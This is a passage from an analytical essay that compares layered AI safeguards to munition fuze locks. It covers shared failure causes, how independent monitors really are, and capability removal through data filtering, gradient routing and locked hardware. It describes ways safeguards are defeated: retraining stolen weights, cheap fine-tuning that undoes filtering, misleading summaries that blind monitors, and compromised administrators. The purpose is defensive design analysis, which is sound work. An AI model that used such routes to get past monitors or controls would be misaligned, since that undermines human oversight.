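Real attempts are not independent. People learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better than their first, and they can reuse a successful approach until the developer notices. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that researchers have repeatedly defeated AI safeguards that once looked robust, including layered ones.

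Fuze engineers can treat a common cause of failure, such as a fire or a stray voltage, as an event that occurs at a certain rate. But an attacker who finds a weakness shared by an AI gate's conditions can exploit it every time. A weakness that affects one ordinary request in a million may hardly matter until someone discovers it.

### Causes that defeat every condition

Some failures bypass the conditions. A thief who copies the model's weights escapes every identity check, account ban and outside monitor. Only the model's trained refusals remain, and the thief can weaken them by retraining the model. Fighters have likewise bypassed fuze locks by reusing explosives from captured shells without the fuzes.

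An administrator is another possible common cause of failure. Suppose one person can approve customers, change the monitors' settings and lift account bans. An intruder who takes over that person's account can satisfy or switch off every condition, though each would have worked against someone without that access. A dishonest administrator could do the same without breaking in.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar failure in systems that separate a model with privileges from one that handles untrusted text. A successful attack on the privileged model leaves only one layer of protection.

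Software faults can have the same effect without any attacker. If several conditions rely on the same database of customer permissions, one wrong entry could satisfy them all. OpenAI's faulty identity check shows that such records can be wrong, although that fault affected only one of OpenAI's conditions.

In a fault tree, theft of the weights joins the other routes through an OR gate at the top, as would a failure of the housing that holds both locks of a fuze. If the chance of theft were 1 percent a year, the yearly chance that the capability escaped the gate would be at least 1 percent, however many conditions the gate had. Better protection for the weights would then reduce the risk more than another condition on requests.

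A developer can turn some of these single causes into AND gates. For instance, it could require two administrators with separate credentials to approve any change that affects more than one condition, so an intruder would need to take over both accounts. This helps only if the accounts are independent, since one person who can reset both passwords would still be a single point of failure.

### Conditions inside and outside the model

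Some conditions depend on the model itself, while others use evidence that the model does not produce. The table compares five of them:

| Condition | Location | What it examines | When it might fail along with another condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Inside the model | The request and its context | The same wording misleads a monitor |
| Classifier on internal activity | Outside, but reads the inside | Patterns in the model as it works | The model itself misreads the request |
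| Second model as a monitor | Outside | The conversation | It shares a blind spot with the first model |
| Fixed rule | Outside | The text of a proposed action | The action is of a kind that nobody foresaw |
| Security key | Outside | A physical device | An approved user is dishonest, so the identity check fails too |

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how well two kinds of outside check work together. The checks reviewed actions that an AI agent proposed to take on a computer, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges. Of 1,119 actions, 560 were ones that a gate should block, and Yang counted how many of those each pair missed:

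| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model together did about as well as independence predicts, but the two models together missed almost five times as many actions as they would have if their failures were independent. Models from different companies shared about as many misses as models from the same company. This is good evidence that using different methods matters more than using different suppliers, and it supports the fuze designer's preference for locks that work in different ways.

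However, a rule can be independent without being very useful. The rules missed 53 percent of a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't designed for. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced misses by the rules across all 560 actions by a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. On another research team's collection of risky commands, the rules and models were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

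Nobody in Yang's test was trying to defeat the checks. Both kinds of check also read the same text, so an attacker who controls the text can try to satisfy both. A security key avoids this problem, but it doesn't stop an approved user with bad intentions.

Two outside monitors can fail together if both read a summary that the main model wrote, because a misleading summary can cause both to miss the same problem. Moving a check to another computer therefore does not by itself make it independent. A fuze has the same weakness when one guidance computer generates the signals for both arming environments. To avoid this shared failure, the monitors would need to see the original request and the actions themselves.

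### Evidence of real independence

The most direct test of independence is to run the same forbidden requests through every condition and record every verdict, even after one condition has refused. Records from normal use often lack some of these verdicts. In OpenAI's system, for example, the safety reasoner never examines content that the topic classifiers miss, so we can't tell from the records whether it would have missed that content too.

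Strong dependence is easy to detect this way. In the three-condition example, 500 of 10,000 forbidden attempts would pass the first condition. About 25 of those would also pass the second if the conditions were independent, compared with about 250 in the dependent case. Weak but dangerous dependence is much harder to detect. To rule out a shared cause that opens the gate once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without the gate opening.

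Yang found no significant correlation between the rules and the models, but this doesn't show that no link exists. Yang then applied a stricter test of whether any link was small enough to ignore, and none of the four pairs of rules and models passed. For three of them, the 560 actions were too few to pass the main test even if the checks had been perfectly independent. Yang therefore concludes that independence "was not established".

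Even a good result applies only to the models that produced it. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different model version from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, only the record of which model had answered showed the change. A developer that updates a monitor should repeat the joint test, much as a fuze needs a new certificate when its configuration changes.

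Alotaibi and Ahmed explain why a developer has to test the complete gate as well as its separate safeguards. Testing each safeguard against attempts aimed at it shows which kinds of harm can get past it, and testing the safeguards on identical requests shows whether they fail together. Neither test predicts how the complete gate will perform, because one safeguard may change what the next one receives. From separate tests, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that their stack would wrongly refuse 60 percent of harmless requests, but the complete stack refused 83 percent.

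Gorbett and colleagues offer a check for real traffic, where nobody knows the right answers. They give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models label both statements true, they must share an error. The check can prove dependence but not independence, because it can't distinguish two models that confidently get both statements wrong from two that get both right.

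Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. They also consider the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it. A developer that multiplies the failure probabilities of its gate conditions to claim a one-in-a-million chance of failure therefore needs to explain why the conditions have nothing important in common.

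An AI developer could look for models, training data, written policies, databases and administrators that several conditions share, just as fuze engineers look for parts that both locks depend on. The developer could then assume that each of these has failed, as Army analysts do with software, and test whether the remaining conditions still hold. If testers can open the whole gate with one administrator's credentials, the conditions are not independent, even if they rarely fail together on ordinary requests.

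## Can the dangerous capability be kept apart from the model until it is needed?

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data, or by confining it to a removable part of the network. Either method protects against cleverly worded requests better than a refusal does, because the model contains much less of the knowledge. But someone with a copy of the weights may be able to put the knowledge back for less than $100 of computing time. It is also unclear whether either method would work for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

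### Out of line or only switched off

Most AI gates work like a fuze that withholds the firing energy but leaves its detonator in line. The model already has the dangerous ability, and the gate only controls its use. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe refusals and classifiers as "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has".

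*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a gate of this kind. If someone asks about the surface proteins of a virus, the system recognises a high-risk topic and checks whether the user has a biosafety certificate. It answers if they do and asks for verification if they don't. If the system fails to recognise the topic, it never checks for the certificate.

The alternative is to give the public a model that lacks the ability. This suits AI better than it suits munitions. A shell without a detonator is useless, but a chatbot without advanced virology can still do nearly everything its users want. The main options differ in where the ability is while the gate is closed, and in how far anyone has built them:

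| Approach | Where the ability is while locked | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, monitors and identity checks | In the running model | In use |
| Password lock | In the running model | Research test |
| Data filtering | Largely absent from the model | In use, with few published details |
| Removable module | In a part that the developer leaves out | Research, on small models |
| Specialist model | In a separate model | In use |
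| Hardware-bound weights | In encrypted files | Partly built, mostly proposed |

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text. In data filtering, developers remove documents on a dangerous topic before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with questions about biology that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Their filter had two stages:

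1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and flagged those with two or more.
2. A small AI classifier examined the flagged documents and removed those that were about the dangerous topic.

More than 90 percent of documents passed the word search and didn't need to go through the classifier, so filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. A stricter version, without the classifier, removed every document the word search flagged, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, on filtered and unfiltered text.

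The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, in which a model has to judge each answer without seeing the others.

An attacker who has the weights can try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or training the model further on new text. Several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues reported substantial resistance to fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text. The knowledge also did not return after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

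O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps is enough, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take the same result as the amount of training needed to undo the filter, and estimate that this training costs less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, and note that the harmless biology questions and the related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. How well a filter protects a downloadable model therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find the missing data.

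Maiwald and colleagues studied the filtering of training data for specialised biological models, which are smaller than chatbots and easier to retrain. The developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left out many viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made predictions about viral proteins worse and left other predictions largely unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. But in tests of predicting how mutations affect proteins, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 at most.

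Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering single words or phrases out of training data works better than removing whole documents. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. Their largest model filtered by word and phrase, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The model filtered by word and phrase scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology.

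Anthropic's own experiment had a more modest effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to chance, so much of the ability remained.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

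A model can use facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

This weakness is less serious than it looks if the attacker could have read the passages directly, but it matters more if the attacker has the documents and lacks the training to apply them.

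O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a developer that runs the model on its own servers could keep dangerous documents in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to a detonator held out of line, because the knowledge stays outside the model until the conditions for access are met. It would work better for facts than for skills, since a model can look up a fact but may need long training to acquire a skill.

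### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Filtering alone has no equivalent of arming, because an approved researcher gets the same model as everyone else, one that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Gradient routing trains a single model that can work with or without that knowledge.

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and a program calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. These calculated changes are called gradients. Since every document can change every weight, knowledge of any topic spreads through the whole network. Gradient routing limits the spread:

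1. Developers set aside a small part of the network for the dangerous topic and label training text on that topic.
2. When the model trains on labelled text, they block or limit changes to the weights outside that part, so the knowledge collects inside it.
3. For at least some of the other text, they may switch the part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. After training, they delete the part, or keep it for approved users only.

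*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method. In their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed only 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus" and "genome". Deleting the part those tokens were routed to at first damaged the model's predictions of all text, so they repaired it with brief general training. They then retrained it briefly on virology to see how easily the knowledge came back. The model's error was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, compared with 0.03 higher on general text.

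Labels don't have to be complete for this to work. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one place in a network, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, an effect they call absorption. Once the set-aside part predicts a topic well, it also reduces the errors on related unlabeled text, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn. Filtering lacks this protection, because the whole model can learn from any document the filter misses.

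### What removal costs

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, introduced a version called selective gradient masking. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (a weak filter) and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science (a strict filter).

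Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter, and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. In exchange, the model's general ability fell to what an ordinary model would have reached with about 5 percent less computing. They then measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring the biology back:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
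| Unlearning, applied to a finished model | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Deleting the set-aside part was about as hard to reverse as never having trained on the subject. Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training, lasted one-seventh as long.

Another of their tests shows how much absorption can help. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, tried to confine the Spanish to one part of the network, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about one million.

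Roland and colleagues extended the idea to four topics at once, giving a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Because each module can be on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would require 16 runs. The versions they tested performed about as well as separately filtered models.

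Roland and colleagues scored each model by the share of a full training run that an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. In an earlier test with children's stories, the modular model scored 94 percent on general ability, against 96 percent for filtered models. On the four specialist topics, when half the training text had no labels, their method reduced the removed abilities to 60 percent, while filtering reduced them only to 85 percent.

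The 60 percent figure probably overstates how much dangerous ability remains, because a model that has never studied virology can still predict much of a virology paper from its general knowledge of English and science. But this does not show that the remaining ability is harmless. Among the models Roland and colleagues tested, which had up to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost a greater share of the removed abilities but were still better at them than smaller models.

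The attacks in these tests were also mild. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per topic, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the ability. They don't know what happens when a developer later trains a modular model to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied the method to its production models by July 2026.

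### Is a removable module a barrier or a switch?

The protection depends on where the developer keeps the module. If the developer deletes it before releasing the weights, no request or software fault can switch it back on. If it stays on the server and software controls when it is used, the design is closer to a fuze with an electronic switch. Roland and colleagues found that they could turn a module up gradually, and that full strength restored the ability to its normal level. With the module on the server, one wrong entry in a permissions database could restore the ability by accident.

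A developer could avoid this by storing the modules separately and loading them only onto servers for approved users. This would also help against theft of the weights, which bypasses nearly all of today's gate conditions. A thief who copied the general model would still need to steal the module, or find the data and retrain. The two thefts would be independent only if the two stores had different keys and different administrators.

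Users can see similar behavior from a password-locked model, but the ability is always present in it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to imitate a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contains a password, and to give strong answers when it does. The training also includes wrong passwords, so that only the right one works. The researchers built these models to test methods of uncovering hidden abilities, and further training can bring out the ability without the password. Used as a safeguard, the lock would be a single barrier that anyone who learned the password could get past.

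### Specialist models and locked chips

Developers can also put the dangerous ability in a separate model. OpenAI already does this to some extent with GPT-6 Cyber, which requires its own approval. But the general model, GPT-6 Astra, also has dangerous hacking abilities, so the arrangement separates permissions more than abilities. Fully separating the abilities would require a general model that was poor at hacking.

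ITPro reports that Anthropic said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training. Anthropic also gave the model safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls for research on a related idea, limiting a general model to particular defensive tasks.

Full copies of a large model are expensive to run, especially if few people use the specialist version. Roland and colleagues tested a cheaper method, where developers train a general model on filtered data and then attach a small add-on for each specialist topic. The add-ons worked about as well as built-in modules when only one was active, but performance generally fell when several were active at once. A laboratory that needed both virology and specialised code might therefore get a worse model than one that needed only virology.

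Hardware could keep a model's weights locked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. The processor would encrypt the weights before they left the case, so that only approved chips could decrypt them. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The device could also stop working unless its owner installed an update every few months, so access would end by itself, much as the charge drains from an electronic fuze.

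Some of the components exist. By April 2025, AI chips offered a form of hardware encryption called confidential computing, but it did not yet support jobs that ran across several chips. The complete system was only a proposal. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but warned that early versions might have to compromise on security.

Locked chips would make stolen files useless without an approved device, but they would not stop an approved user from making a harmful request on an approved chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could refuse to run a model without its other safeguards, but the protection against misuse would then be only as good as those safeguards.

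### Can anyone separate the dangerous from the useful?

All these methods except locked chips assume that developers can tell dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, but the two often overlap. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. A narrow filter might leave enough for a model to work out what was removed, while a broad one could make the model useless for biology.

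Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw in the software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats whether filtering can limit such closely connected abilities as an open question. The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built does not answer it. They trained the module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, which is very different from breaking into a computer. The general part of their model also still learned from large amounts of ordinary code.

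Cloud and colleagues reply that removing an ability may always harm the abilities connected with it, but that gradient routing could reduce the harm by removing a smaller set. The Wikipedia experiment supports this, since selective gradient masking reduced performance in neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and much less well against general tendencies such as rudeness. Facts about particular pathogens are of the first kind, but skill at finding flaws in software probably is not, because a model can build it from everything it learns about programming.

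A model may regain even precise facts that have been removed. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which tests removable neurons for individual Wikipedia articles, notes that a model can infer some facts from shared knowledge or from a closely related article. In an online discussion of the modular method, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models could learn continually and work out what they lacked. Someone replied that it would, because the model would first have to take in a lot of text, which a developer running the model could watch for. This is a fair defence of removal as an extra obstacle, but it relies on the monitoring that removal was supposed to make less important. It also doesn't apply to models that people run on their own machines.

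### Should the capability exist at all?

Designing a gate assumes that the dangerous thing will be built. An engineer can keep adding locks, warnings and passwords to a bomb without asking whether it needs a detonator. MIL-STD-1316 does not cover that question, since it applies only after an armed service has decided it wants the weapon. AI developers may never have made such a decision, because they often discover a model's abilities only after training it. A well-designed gate could then make it look as if the developers had deliberately chosen to build a capability that emerged by accident.

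One objection to leaving dangerous capabilities out of a model is that some of them are also valuable. Mozilla used a model to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, which required a model that could find them. Another objection is that leaving a capability out may only delay the danger, because other developers will build it. O'Brien and colleagues report that models with downloadable weights tend to trail the leading closed models by only six to twelve months. This second objection is too broad, since any developer could use it to justify any capability. At most, it supports building defensive tools quickly.

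The objection is strongest for abilities that few people need. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a chatbot that can help design a new pathogen, and with filtering a developer could leave out much of that knowledge and still offer nearly everything else. Before designing a gate, the developer ought to show that approved users need the ability and that a separate database or specialist model would not serve them.

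Many more people have a legitimate need for hacking ability, and separation works less well for it. A developer that avoided building it might also make the model worse at programming, which would be a large commercial sacrifice. This does not refute the objection, because the ability could be dangerous enough to justify the sacrifice.
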